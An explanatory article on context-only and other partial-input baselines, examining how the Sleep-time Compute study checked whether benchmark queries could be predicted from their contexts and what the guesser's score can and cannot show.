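# Context-only baselines: testing whether benchmark questions can be guessed from their context

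## What is a context-only baseline, and why would anyone run one?

A context-only baseline checks whether a language model can guess a test's questions from the background material supplied before them. (A baseline is a deliberately simple method that other methods should outperform.) Evaluators give a model the background and withhold the question. The model guesses the question and answers its own guess, and the evaluators mark that answer against the key for the real question. If the model does badly, they usually conclude that nobody could have predicted the questions.

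The check is most useful in research on systems that do their reasoning early, while they wait for a user's question. Lin, Snell and colleagues ran it on two mathematics benchmarks in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), their study of such a system. They split each test item into a context *c*, a query *q* (the question about that context) and an answer *a*. The context is whatever the model can have before the question arrives, such as a document, a codebase or the opening sentences of a word problem. Several queries may share one context.

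In one of their items, the context *c* describes a juggler with 240 balls. A quarter are tennis balls and the rest are golf balls. A third of the tennis balls are black, and a fifth of those are marked. A third of the golf balls are cyan, and half of those are marked. The query *q* is "How many marked balls are there in total?" Of the 60 tennis balls, 20 are black and 4 of those are marked. Of the 180 golf balls, 60 are cyan and 30 of those are marked, so the answer *a* is 34.

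The question in this item is easy to guess from its context. The context divides up the balls until it reaches the marked ones of each sort but doesn't add them, so the obvious question is how many marked balls there are in total. Lin and colleagues list it as the question most predictable from its context in the harder of their two grade-school sets. Other questions would also fit, such as how many golf balls are not cyan (120) or how many black tennis balls are unmarked (16). The context-only baseline, "the guesser" for short, has to pick one.

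### Four ways to present the same item

An evaluator can show a model both parts of an item, either part alone, or neither. Each arrangement brings a different fault to light.

| Condition | What the model gets | What an evaluator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | *c* and *q* | Whether the model can solve the item at all |
| Context only | *c* | Whether the query is easy to foresee |
| Query only | *q* | Whether the answer comes from memory or from the wording |
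| Neither | The answer format at most | What blind guessing earns |

Researchers normally report the full-input score, and the other scores are hard to interpret without it. If a model cannot reach 34 with the whole problem, its failure with *c* alone is no evidence that the query was hard to guess. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formula for tests of systems that look up documents before they answer. It subtracts accuracy with no documents from accuracy with the correct documents, and a wide gap means that accuracy depends on the documents.

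A no-context baseline is a model that gets the query without the context. Without the juggler's inventory, the input is only "How many marked balls are there in total?", and the model cannot work out that the answer is 34. If it answered 34 anyway, it would have either guessed correctly or been trained on the item. Researchers call the presence of benchmark items in training data contamination. Liu and colleagues use the term "leakage error" for accuracy without context, and they expect it to rise as a benchmark ages and more of its items enter training data. On QASC, one of the older benchmarks they tested, GPT-5 answered 75% of the questions correctly without any documents.

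That figure does not prove contamination, because ordinary knowledge has the same effect. *VQA* (Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015), a benchmark of questions about images, gives the example of a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, which people can often answer without the picture. *LastingBench* (2025) removes the context to detect memorised training data, but this test would also flag a correct answer to the hydrant question as memorised.

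The wording of a question can also give away its answer. An artifact is a pattern, created by the way a dataset was made, that allows correct answers without the intended skill. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied sentences that paid crowd workers had written for a test of inference. The workers had to contradict a given description. For a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. Enough workers used "not" and similar words that negation alone hinted at the label "contradiction". *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes the same problem in argument reasoning, fact verification and questions meant to need several steps, and warns that it can make overall scores overstate progress.

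The guessing floor is the score to expect from guessing answers without seeing the context or the query. On multiple-choice tests, it is usually one divided by the number of choices, which is how *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) defines its random baseline. The same paper adds a stricter baseline, in which a model picks the answer choice to which it assigns the highest probability without seeing the question. This beats random guessing if the wrong choices are implausible even without the question.

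Lopsided answer keys also raise the floor. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) examined ten datasets. In one of them, which has only two labels, always choosing the more common label gets 85% of the test set right. An evaluator who assumed a floor of 50% would badly misjudge any score on it. The floor can be well above zero for free-form answers too. On the questions about images that Antol and colleagues collected, always answering "yes" scores 29.66%, and "2" makes up about a quarter of all numerical answers to questions about photographs. In the juggler example, the floor must be very low, since few items will have 34 as their answer.

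*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten image benchmarks with two to five options per item, where random guessing scores between 20% and 50%. It cut every item to two options so that chance would be 50% on all of them. With the images withheld, the 20 models tested scored between 49% and 60%, so even the best was only about 10 points above chance.

### Working on the context before the query arrives

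In an ordinary test the model receives the context *c* and the question *q* together, so it makes little difference whether someone could have predicted *q* from *c*. Predictability matters when a system gets *c* in advance and has time to work on it.

Suppose a system receives the juggler's inventory overnight. It can work out that there are 60 tennis balls and 180 golf balls, that 20 are black and 60 cyan, and that 4 tennis balls and 30 golf balls are marked. It writes all of this into an enriched context, *c′* in the notation of Lin and colleagues. In the morning, one user asks for the total number of marked balls, which takes the system one addition. Another asks for the number of unmarked cyan balls, and one subtraction gives 30. The system does the overnight work once and saves time on every later query.

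Another system might spend the night trying to guess the query. It predicts a question about the total number of marked balls, stores "34" and discards everything else. On the juggler item, this system looks even better than the one that prepared properly, because it answers correctly without any further reasoning. But it can't answer the query about unmarked cyan balls. A benchmark with one obvious query per context would never include that second query, so its scores wouldn't show the difference between the two systems. It would measure guessing, and its authors would report the result as evidence of reusable preparation.

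Preparing without the query is harder, for people as well as models. Kang and colleagues let participants look at an image for as long as they liked. Participants who read the question beforehand chose the correct one of two options 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who saw the question only after the image was gone. Anyone who doesn't know what to look for has to prepare for more possible questions. If the query is obvious from the context, that difficulty disappears, and the test no longer measures advance preparation.

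A context-only baseline guesses one query from the context and answers it before the real query arrives, so its score is a rough estimate of what a single stored answer could score. If a system with time to prepare scores 80% and the baseline scores 75%, the preparation may amount to little more than good guesswork. If the baseline scores only 10%, the prepared system must have got most of its correct answers some other way, presumably by using its notes once it knew what the user wanted.

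This estimate is limited because the guesser gets only one guess, while a system could store answers to twenty likely questions and look up whichever one matches. *Panini* (2026), a memory system for language models, comes fairly close to that design. It turns incoming text into a network of linked question-and-answer pairs. On six question-answering benchmarks, it then needs 2 to 30 times fewer context tokens (the word fragments that models process) at answering time than competing systems. Whether to call such a store guesswork or preparation is partly a matter of taste, since a large enough stock of answers is itself reusable. Lin and colleagues also count anticipating likely questions as part of their method, so they welcome some predictability. That is presumably why they set out to show only that their queries are not *trivially* guessable.

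### The family of partial-input baselines

Evaluators were withholding parts of test items long before anyone used the term sleep-time compute. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) use the general name partial-input baseline for a model that deliberately ignores part of the input, so that evaluators can see how much it scores regardless. The best-known predecessors of the context-only baseline are the hypothesis-only model, from tests where a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, and the question-only model, from tests about images. Poliak and colleagues call the premise the "context", so their hypothesis-only model is a no-context baseline, the reverse of the guesser, and so are question-only models. A closer relative is the passage-only model of Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension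 Require?*, which gets a reading passage without its question. They urged researchers to report scores with the questions omitted and with the passages omitted, because a new system's gains might come from sorting passages better while ignoring the questions. In the procedure that Feng and colleagues describe, evaluators remove the withheld part from both the training set and the test set and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Such a model can learn which answers tend to go with which passages without inferring the question, whereas the guesser in the study by Lin and colleagues is a ready-made language model that has to settle on a likely query and answer it.

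### From a low score to a sound benchmark

When the guesser scores low, people usually conclude that the queries are not predictable and that the benchmark is therefore sound. A benchmark is sound if its scores reflect the ability it is said to measure, a property known as construct validity. The step from a low score to unpredictability and the step from unpredictability to soundness each need their own support.

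*SEA-NLI* (2026) tests whether models can judge inferences that draw on Southeast Asian culture. In its hypothesis-only check, which leaves out the premise, two models scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random choice among three labels. The paper concludes both that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and that it "requires the model to reason over the premise-hypothesis pair". The scores are F1 scores, which combine a model's false alarms and its misses. If they are averages over three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would get about 17%, however many clues the hypotheses contained. The low scores may therefore reflect how the models behave without a premise, and the hypotheses could still contain clues that another model could use.

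Lin and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion, that their questions are "not trivially predictable from the context". This claim is only about predictability. Soundness becomes relevant when they, or their readers, treat gains on these benchmarks as evidence that early reasoning produces something reusable.

The juggler example shows that a low score doesn't always mean the query was hard to predict. A guesser might predict the query exactly but still score zero because it misread the clause about the cyan balls, counted all 60 of them as marked and answered 64.

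Knowing whether queries can be guessed from their contexts is not enough to establish that a benchmark is sound. Feng and colleagues point out that when a partial-input baseline fails, it rules out only one way a dataset can be broken. Even if none of its queries could be guessed from their contexts, a benchmark could still have errors in its answer key, items that the models saw in training, or clues that appear only when a model has both *c* and *q*.

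## How was the check run in the sleep-time compute study?

Lin and colleagues use the term sleep-time compute for reasoning that a language model does about a context while it would otherwise be idle. They mainly studied how much of the work of answering a question a model could finish before anyone asked it. The context-only baseline was a side check on their test items, reported in one paragraph and two plots in an appendix. It used the main experiment's datasets and some of its models.

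### Reasoning before and after the query

Lin and colleagues write ordinary use, in which the query *q* and the context *c* arrive together, as:

T_B(q, c) → a

T is the method the model uses to reason while the user waits, and B is the budget, the amount of reasoning the model may do. Researchers call this reasoning test-time compute. If a user asks ten questions about one document, the model works through the document ten times.

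Sleep-time compute divides the job into two steps:

S(c) → c′

T_b(q, c′) → a

In step S, the model is given only the context and rewrites it as the enriched context *c′*. When the query arrives, the model answers it from *c′* with a budget b much smaller than B, because *c′* already contains much of the reasoning.

Lin and colleagues gave the model one function that replaces its current notes with a new version and another that ends the process. The model could rewrite the notes up to ten times. Its general instruction was to draw every logical conclusion and hypothesis it could from the material.

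The instructions also asked the model to guess the query. For contest problems, the prompt added that the rest of the problem would come later, and that the model should predict how it might continue and compute results that could help. For grade-school problems, the prompt used at the answering stage told the model to look in the notes for possible questions and their answers. All but one version of that prompt also told it not to recompute anything it found there. A model that follows these instructions may just look up the answer to a question it predicted earlier.

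Lin and colleagues chose models that did badly with little test-time reasoning and improved with more. On grade-school problems they used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and varied the amount of reasoning with five prompts, ranging from a request for a single sentence with the number in it to a request to reason aloud and recheck every figure. Two of the five prompts are identical as printed, so there may have been only four different budgets. On contest problems they used four models trained to reason at length: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1. The first three have a setting for reasoning effort. The researchers controlled the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning directly.

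Models with prepared notes needed about a fifth of the test-time compute to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the grade-school problems and up to 18% on the contest problems. However, five sets of notes written in parallel generally worked better than ten. Notes helped most when the test-time budget was small. At the largest budgets on the grade-school problems, a model that got the whole problem at once did slightly better than one with notes, perhaps because the notes contained distractions. The gains for o1 were small.

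Lin and colleagues also compared sleep-time compute with pass@k, in which a model produces several answers and gets credit if any of them is right. This standard is generous, because a user would not know which answer to pick. Sleep-time compute still generally scored higher for the same number of test-time tokens.

### Cutting finished problems in two

Standard mathematics problems don't separate context from query, so Lin and colleagues split existing problems, using the last sentence as the query and everything before it as the context. They call the results "stateful" datasets because they imitate a system that keeps a context between queries.

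Stateful GSM-Symbolic comes from GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 collection of grade-school word problems built from templates. Lin and colleagues used its two harder versions, P1 and P2, which add one and two clauses to the original problems. P1 has 5,000 items and P2 has 2,500. One item describes another juggler, who has 800 balls. A quarter are tennis balls, half of those are indigo, and a tenth of the indigo ones are marked. The context ends there, and the query asks how many marked indigo tennis balls there are. The answer is 10, the size of the last group described in the context.

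In other items, the split between context and query leaves a necessary fact in the query. Isabella and Pavel have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store. They take 19 minutes to reach the library, 11 more to reach the park, and then twice the time spent so far to reach the mall. The query asks how much longer they have if they had already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee. A guesser could easily foresee a question about the time left, but it would answer 109 minutes instead of the correct 61 unless it also guessed the coffee stop and its exact length. Lin and colleagues list this query as the least predictable in P1, but it is unpredictable mostly because of where they split the problem.

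Stateful AIME has 60 items from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has about one chance in a thousand of being correct.

In one of the 2024 problems, Alice and Bob take turns removing either one token or four from a stack of *n* tokens. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The query is how many values of *n* up to 2024 let Bob force a win. A model with only the context can work out that Bob wins if *n* leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. Given the query, it then only has to count these values to get 809. A model guessing the answer without the query could do the same work but would still have to guess the limit of 2024, although the year of the contest would be a sensible choice.

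In a couple of contest problems, the question came before the last sentence, so Lin and colleagues rearranged the sentences by hand to put the question in the query. A few problems consist of one sentence, which became the query and left the context empty. An empty context leaves a model nothing to prepare and a guesser nothing to guess from, so these problems lower the guesser's average without providing any evidence about whether queries can be predicted from contexts. Lin and colleagues don't say how many there are. In a set of 30 problems, which is one year of the exam, each is worth more than three percentage points, so even a few could visibly lower the average.

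They also removed the code for the diagrams in geometry problems, after making sure that each problem could be solved without its diagram. This code can contain exact side lengths, so a model could have read off an answer without solving the problem, and a guesser could have scored well on these problems for a reason unrelated to how predictable the query was.

The exam's answer format also makes some queries much easier to guess. Answers must be whole numbers, so a problem whose result is a fraction often ends with an instruction to add the numerator and denominator. One 2024 problem describes a lottery, states that the probability of Jen winning the grand prize, given that she has won a prize, is *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and ends with "Find *m* + *n*." If the last sentence is the query, the context contains everything except that instruction, which anyone familiar with the exam could guess.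 Lin and colleagues may have rearranged some problems of this kind, but the ending is so common that "a couple" of changes probably didn't cover them all, and the guesser effectively had the full input for any that remained.

### The guesser's instructions and its scores

The appendix describes the baseline in a single sentence. Lin and colleagues print their prompts for taking notes, answering and writing extra questions, but not the prompt for the guesser. It is therefore unclear whether the guesser had to write down its guess before answering, or whether they told it that the text was part of an AIME problem, as they told the note-taking model. That information would indicate what kind of answer to give and what kind of ending to expect.

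Two plots show the results, with accuracy plotted against the average number of tokens generated per question at test time. The plot for Stateful GSM-Symbolic covers P1 and P2, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. It is easy to misread because its legend has the same labels as the main results plot. In the main plot, the line labelled "gpt-4o" shows the model given the whole problem, but here the caption indicates that it shows the guesser.

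The conclusion about Stateful AIME is broader than the results plotted for it. The plot shows guesser results only for o3-mini and o1, not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. It also leaves out the 2025 problems, which make up half of the dataset, and covers only those from 2024.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the two plots that sleep-time compute "significantly outperforms" the baseline on both datasets. They seem to mean that it wins by a wide margin, as they don't report a statistical test. They also don't give the guesser's exact scores. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), a dissertation by one of the study's co-authors, repeats the description and the plots but doesn't give the scores either. The axes of the plots allow some rough estimates.

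On Stateful GSM-Symbolic, the vertical axis has marks from 0% to 80%. In the main plot for the same dataset, where the models see the query, the lowest mark is 20%. The guesser's worst scores were therefore probably close to zero, unless the researchers chose to start the axis there.

The AIME plot is more surprising. Its lowest axis mark is 30% for o3-mini, with marks every 10 points, and 25% for o1, with marks every 5 points. The axis would normally have a mark at 20% if either line had gone down that far, so both models probably stayed above 20% at every budget when guessing from context alone. That would mean each answered more than six of the 30 problems from 2024 correctly without the final sentence, on an exam where blind guessing would almost never get even one right. The lottery problem suggests one reason for this, and the models might also have seen the 2024 problems in training.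 The top marks are 70% for o3-mini and 60% for o1, so sleep-time compute could still have had a large lead.

The plots' horizontal axis also counts only test-time tokens, which leaves out the many more that the system with notes had already used for preparation. According to Lin and colleagues, the guesser had only the raw context and had to do all its guessing and solving within the tokens shown. Some of the gap between the lines may come from the extra preparation, and the rest from knowing the query. Plotting the guesser beside a model with the full problem and the same token budget would have separated these two effects more cleanly.

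The size of the budget also matters because Lin and colleagues deliberately chose models that perform poorly with little reasoning. A model guessing with a small budget may often have predicted the query correctly and then failed to solve it.

### No record of what the guesser guessed

Lin and colleagues marked only the guesser's final answers. They don't report any of its guessed queries, or how many matched the real ones, so a reader can't tell whether a wrong answer came from guessing the wrong query or from a mathematical mistake after guessing the right one.

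*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has a simple way to record this. Unlike a context-only baseline, it gives the model only the answer choices. The model has to pick an answer, explain its choice, and guess the missing question. A second model then compares the guess with the original question. It reports an exact match if the two mean the same thing, and a "knowledge match" if someone who knew the answer to the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

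Both categories would be useful for Stateful AIME. The guesser might read the rules of the token game and predict the question "For which values of *n* can Bob force a win?" This differs from the real query, and its answer isn't a single number, so a marker who looked only at the final answer would record a failure. But anyone who could answer the predicted question would need only a quick count to answer the real one, so by the standard in *BenchMarker* it would be a knowledge match. Lin and colleagues could have added this comparison with only one more model call per item.

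### The datasets without a guesser

The study has two other datasets, and Lin and colleagues report no context-only baseline for either of them.

| Dataset | Size | Query | Context-only results plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful GSM-Symbolic | 7,500 items | Last sentence of a word problem | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o |
| Stateful AIME | 60 items | Last sentence of a contest problem | o3-mini and o1, 2024 problems only |
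| Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic | 17,540 queries on 1,595 contexts | Original query or one written by o3-mini | None |
| SWE-Features | 33 code changes | Description of a feature to build | None |

Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic tests whether one set of notes can serve several queries. Lin and colleagues gave o3-mini each context with its original query and answer, and had it generate about ten more questions that someone could plausibly ask about that context. Assuming that a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated beforehand, they found that sleep-time compute reduced the average cost per query by a factor of up to 2.5 with ten queries per context. With only one query per context, preparation was less economical.

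Predictable queries are a bigger concern here than on the other mathematics datasets, because a language model wrote most of the queries to be plausible questions about the context. In the published example, Sofia collects toys for her brother, including a tower of 28 stacking rings. The original query asks how many bouncy balls she bought, which takes several steps to work out. One of the new queries asks how many stacking rings are on the tower, a number the context states. Lin and colleagues had asked o3-mini for questions with as many reasoning steps as the original, so the model did not always follow the instruction. Another new query mentions "the 49 bouncy balls", and 49 is the answer to the original query.

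The usual form of the baseline would not work well on this dataset. Each context has roughly eleven queries, so a guesser that gives one answer per context can be right about only one of them, unless some share an answer. Its score could hardly rise above 9%, even if every query were obvious. To test whether the queries are predictable, an evaluator would have to let the guesser list about eleven questions per context and count how many of the actual queries are on the list.

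SWE-Features is closer to everyday use. It consists of 33 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from two open-source projects, Aider and ComfyUI. Each one adds a feature and modifies at least three files. The query describes the feature, and the context is a group of related pull requests that an agent can study, along with the code, before it learns what to build. Lin and colleagues scored the agent by how well the files it modified matched those the developers had modified. Preparation reduced test-time tokens by a factor of up to about 1.5 at low budgets, but the agent did better without it at high budgets.

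Some of the context here would not have been available to a developer before the query. For example, the agent prepared for ComfyUI pull request 931 by studying pull request 5293, which came later. Two other ComfyUI pull requests have no related ones in their groups, so the agent had only the code to study for those.

In a context-only baseline for SWE-Features, the agent would have to guess a feature and change the files that feature would need. It could earn partial credit without guessing the real request, because many features in one project involve the same central files. The score from guessing could therefore be well above zero, and without a baseline there is no way to tell how much of the agent's score comes from knowing which files developers usually change.

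### Later use of the method and the check

When Lin and colleagues announced sleep-time compute on the website of Letta, the company where most of them work, they also released a version of Letta's software that runs two agents together. One talks to the user, and the other reorganises the first one's memory in the background. In the announcement, they report the gains on the mathematics benchmarks and predict benefits for conversation and document analysis, but they don't mention the context-only baseline. In the study, the method helped most with the queries that were most predictable from their contexts. Conversations may well be harder to predict than the last sentence of a word problem, so the results on word problems may not carry over to them.

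*IdleSpec* (2026) tests sleep-time compute in a setting where prediction is harder, with agents that use tools such as web search and have to wait for the results. These agents have to predict what the tool will return instead of a user's next question. *IdleSpec* argues that sleep-time compute assumes predictable queries and that this assumption rarely holds for such agents. Its own method drafts several plans during the wait, some for a useful result and some for a failed one, and lets the agent choose among them or combine them afterwards.

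The main comparison in *IdleSpec* uses the benchmarks GAIA, which has general tasks that require tools, and FRAMES, which has questions that take several searches. Sleep-time compute barely changed the average accuracy of Gemma4-E4B, a small model, raising it from 30.9% to 31.0%. It lowered the accuracy of another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 33.2% to 29.4%. The method proposed in *IdleSpec* reached 35.5% with Gemma4-E4B and 40.0% with Qwen3.5-4B.

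These results are consistent with its claim about predictability but don't establish it, because the comparison has no context-only baseline. Unhelpful notes could also have distracted the agents, as Lin and colleagues suspected in their own experiments at large budgets. The method used only 13.7% of the available waiting time on GAIA, so too little preparation may explain some of the shortfall. An evaluator could test the claim more directly by having the agent guess what a tool will return, act on that guess, and then compare the guess with the real result.

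*Panini*, the memory system that stores text as linked questions and answers, cites the study as evidence that processing a context in advance can reduce costs and improve accuracy. It objects that the study's notes are enriched but unstructured, and argues that links between stored facts let a system combine them without repeated calls to a language model.

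## What does the guesser's score measure?

The guesser earns a point whenever its final answer equals the one in the answer key. Usually it has to predict the real query and then solve it, but it can also answer some other question and land on the right number by accident. Let *m* be the match rate, the share of items on which the guessed query asks for the same thing as the real one. Let *s* be the chance that the model correctly solves a query it has matched, and *r* the chance that its answer is right even though it guessed the wrong query. The guesser's accuracy *A* is then:

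A = ms + (1 − m)r

Suppose a guesser predicts 30% of the queries, solves half of those, and gets 2% of the others right by luck. The predicted queries contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the rest contribute 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, so *A* is 0.164. The guesser predicted nearly one query in three, but a reader might take the 16% score to mean that it can predict only about one in six.

An evaluator who knows *s* and *r* can work backwards to the match rate:

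m = (A − r) / (s − r)

Lin and colleagues report neither *s* nor *r*, so the score gives only a lower limit on *m*. Since *s* can't be more than 1, the match rate must be at least (A − r) / (1 − r), which is close to *A* when lucky answers are rare. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can guess many of the queries, but a low score is consistent with almost any match rate. The plot's axis suggests that both guessers stayed above 20% on the 2024 AIME problems, so they probably predicted at least a fifth of the queries, unless they remembered the answers from training. If they could solve only half of the queries they predicted, the share would be about two fifths.

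The lucky rate *r* is often near the guessing floor, but it can be higher because questions about the same context tend to have related answers. In the juggler problem with 240 balls, half of the 60 cyan balls have marks. "How many cyan balls are marked?" and "How many cyan balls are unmarked?" both have the answer 30, so a guesser that picks the wrong question of the two still gets the point.

### The effect of a small reasoning budget

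How often a model solves a query depends on how much reasoning it may do, so the guesser's score can change with its reasoning budget even when the queries are equally predictable. For example, with a match rate of 30% and a lucky rate of 2%, the guesser scores 28.4% if its budget lets it solve 90% of the queries it matches, but 4.4% if its budget lets it solve only 10% of them.

This matters for grade-school problems, because the lowest budget in the study allowed only a one-sentence answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the source of those problems, reports how the same models score when they see the whole problem and reason step by step after eight worked examples. GPT-4o-mini answered 81.1% of P1 and 72.4% of P2 correctly, and GPT-4o answered 93.9% and 88.0%.

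If GPT-4o-mini scored 10% as a guesser on P1, solved matched queries at the 81.1% rate, and got a negligible number of lucky answers, its match rate would be about 12%. If the one-sentence limit cut its solving rate to 25%, the same score would imply a match rate of 40%. The guesser's accuracy will therefore tend to rise with its budget even if it predicts the same queries throughout. Some of the rise may also come from better guesses, since a model with more room can weigh several possible endings before choosing one.

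Full-input accuracy only approximates *s*, because the queries that a model can guess may not be typical of the benchmark. Lin and colleagues observe that the more predictable questions in their data are "far simpler" than the less predictable ones. Suppose a model solves half of all the items but 80% of those whose queries it can guess, and it guesses 30%. Its score as a guesser is 24%. Dividing that by the overall 50% would give a match rate of 48%, when the true rate is 30%. The estimate can also be pushed too low, because the guesser uses part of its budget to choose a question and has less left to solve it. An evaluator could avoid both problems by recording the guessed queries and counting *m* directly, for instance with the comparison that *BenchMarker* makes.

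### Good guesses that earn nothing

In P1, the item that Lin and colleagues rank as most predictable is about Yusuf, who has 10 square yards of grapes. Every two-thirds of a square yard has 87 grapes, and he can harvest them every 12 months. That makes 130.5 grapes per square yard, or 1,305 per harvest. The obvious question is how many grapes he can harvest in a year, and a guesser that predicted this question would answer 1,305. The real query is about two years, so the correct answer is 2,610.

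The guesser predicted the subject of the question and did all the arithmetic except one doubling, but it scores zero on this item, which should be the easiest in the set to predict. A better guesser might infer from the mention of a 12-month cycle that the question is probably about several years, but it would still have to choose between two, three and five.

The walk to the grocery store, at the bottom of the same ranking, fails for a different reason. The 48 minutes Isabella and Pavel lost getting coffee appear only in the query, so a guesser that asks how long they have left will answer 109 minutes instead of 61. Unlike the question about two years of grapes, which a guesser could have thought of, this one depends on a fact it had no way of finding out.

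Items like this limit the guesser's match rate no matter how predictable the topic is. If the query introduced a new number in a fifth of a benchmark's items, a guesser that predicted the topic correctly every time could match only about 80% of the queries.

For a system that prepares notes, the two items are almost equally easy. If its notes contain 1,305, it has to double that number, and if they contain 109, it has to subtract 48. The guesser's zero on both items correctly reflects that the notes don't contain the final answers, but it is not evidence that the system could not have anticipated most of the work.

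The lowest-ranked item in P2 shows a mismatch in the opposite direction. Gabriel and Pavel have 212 minutes to walk from home to the gym. They take 29 minutes to reach the library and another 19 to reach the cinema, where they notice they have left their wallets at home. They go back for them and return to the cinema. The query asks how much longer they have to get to the gym "once they reach the cinema for the second time". By then they have made the 48-minute walk between home and the cinema three times, so 68 minutes remain. A guesser that guessed the query was just "How long do they have left?" would also answer 68 and get the point.

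Lin and colleagues' ranking depends on the probability a language model assigns to the exact words of the query, while the guesser's score depends on the final number. A guesser could therefore succeed on the item they rank last in P2 and fail on the one they rank first in P1.

### One guess or several

Allowing only one guess is harsh when several questions are equally natural. If five questions are equally likely given the context, the best possible guesser matches the real one 20% of the time.

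For example, one context in Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic describes Sofia's toys. She has 33 building blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as blocks and animals together, 12 crayons, a book with 9 pages of 13 stickers each, and 28 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 320. The original query asks how many balls were in the tube, and o3-mini wrote ten more queries about the same context.

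To answer the original query, a model adds the blocks and animals (38), doubles the result to get the number of action figures (76), works out the number of stickers (117), adds up everything except the balls (271) and subtracts that from 320 to get 49. Since all eleven queries have different answers, using the same guess for all of them can score at most 9%.

But the working for that one guess provides much more than 9% of the answers. The numbers 38, 76, 117 and 271 each answer one of the new queries, and the context contains the answer to another, the number of stacking rings. Someone who guessed the original query and kept the working would have the answers to six of the eleven.

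The other five are harder to prepare for. Two ask for the sum of an arbitrary selection of toys, one of blocks, action figures and rings (137) and the other of blocks, animals and crayons (50). There are 120 ways to select two or more of the seven sorts of toy, so a guesser would need a very long list to be sure of including both sums. The remaining three change the story by having Sofia get 10 extra bouncy balls, give away 3 stuffed animals, or divide the balls among 7 baskets. As with the coffee stop, these numbers appear only in the query.

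An evaluator could ask for *k* guesses per query and record *m*ₖ, the share of real queries that appear among them. The match rate for one guess doesn't determine the rate for several. If a guesser has a 30% chance of matching any query on each independent attempt, it would on average match 30% of queries with one guess and 83% with five. If instead 30% of the queries are obvious and the rest are impossible to guess, five guesses still match only 30%.

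Lin and colleagues ran the GPT-4o models at temperature zero in their main grade-school experiment, which makes a model choose the most probable next token at every step. If they ran the guesser the same way, it would have made much the same guess about a context every time. A query that was almost as probable as the guess would then have received no credit, just like a query with almost no probability.

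Systems that prepare for users' queries often make several guesses. *PerCache* (2026), which cites sleep-time compute as one of its inspirations, describes a system for mobile devices that predicts queries about a user's data and stores results for them in advance. The number of predictions is a fixed setting, though its designers suggest letting the language model choose the number for each situation. For a system that stores ten predictions, the relevant figure is *m*₁₀, and a check with one guess could make the queries look much less predictable than they are in practice.

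### Luck grows with the number of attempts

If evaluators let a guesser give *k* answers and credit it when any of them is right, its chance of being right by luck rises with *k*. A 2% chance per answer becomes 18% over ten independent answers, so evaluators have to raise the guessing floor to match.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) measures how often guesses are correct when they are made without reading the problem. The paper studies repeated sampling, in which a model makes up to 1,000 attempts at a problem and succeeds if any of them is correct. Its baseline is prompt-agnostic: it ignores the problem and guesses the *k* most common answers in the benchmark's training set every time. For MATH, a collection of challenging mathematics problems, the list begins with 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5.

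On 128 of these problems, a list of 1,000 common answers included the correct one 73% of the time. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 attempts. When Yona and colleagues used only ten attempts from the model and filled the other 990 places from the list, they still got 91%. Every model they tested from Pythia, an older family of open models, did worse than the list.

Yona and colleagues then read ten solutions in which the strongest Pythia model reached the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In a problem about two cyclists, the model wrote that 10 = 4*x* and concluded that *x* = 5, which doesn't follow but is the right answer. A context-only guesser can get points in the same way, and its final answers alone would not show it.

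To correct for luck, Yona and colleagues subtract the baseline's score from the model's and divide by the most that the model could have gained over the baseline:

(model − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct this gives (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. The formula is the same as the one for the match rate, except that it has 1 in place of *s*. Using 1 instead of *s* for a guesser would mean assuming that the model solves every query it predicts.

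How much this correction matters depends on the answer format. If AIME's 1,000 possible answers were all equally common, 20 blind guesses would include the right answer on only 2% of the problems, so luck would explain little of a 40% score from a guesser that listed 20 answers. On a yes-or-no test, two guesses would always include the right answer. Comparing guessed queries with real queries avoids this problem because hitting the right answer by luck no longer counts, although a long enough list could still include the real query by brute force.

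The floor also rises if evaluators try several prompts and report the best result. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes a maximum random baseline for this situation, which is the expected score of the best of several random guessers. On 60 two-choice questions, a random guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages about 60%. Trying many prompts would still make sense for a context-only baseline, because the aim is to find out whether any reasonable guesser can foresee the queries. However, evaluators who hope for a low score have little reason to look for a better prompt.

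### What to compare the score with

Comparing the guesser's score with the guessing floor shows whether the context alone helps at all. If the score is clearly above the floor, the guesser has either predicted some queries or reached their answers another way. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benchmark the guesser could predict.

The ceiling for a guesser's score is the model's full-input accuracy, which is what it would score if it guessed every question perfectly. If the model solves 40% of the items with full input, a guesser's score of 20% is about half of that ceiling. If it solves 95%, the same 20% is about a fifth.

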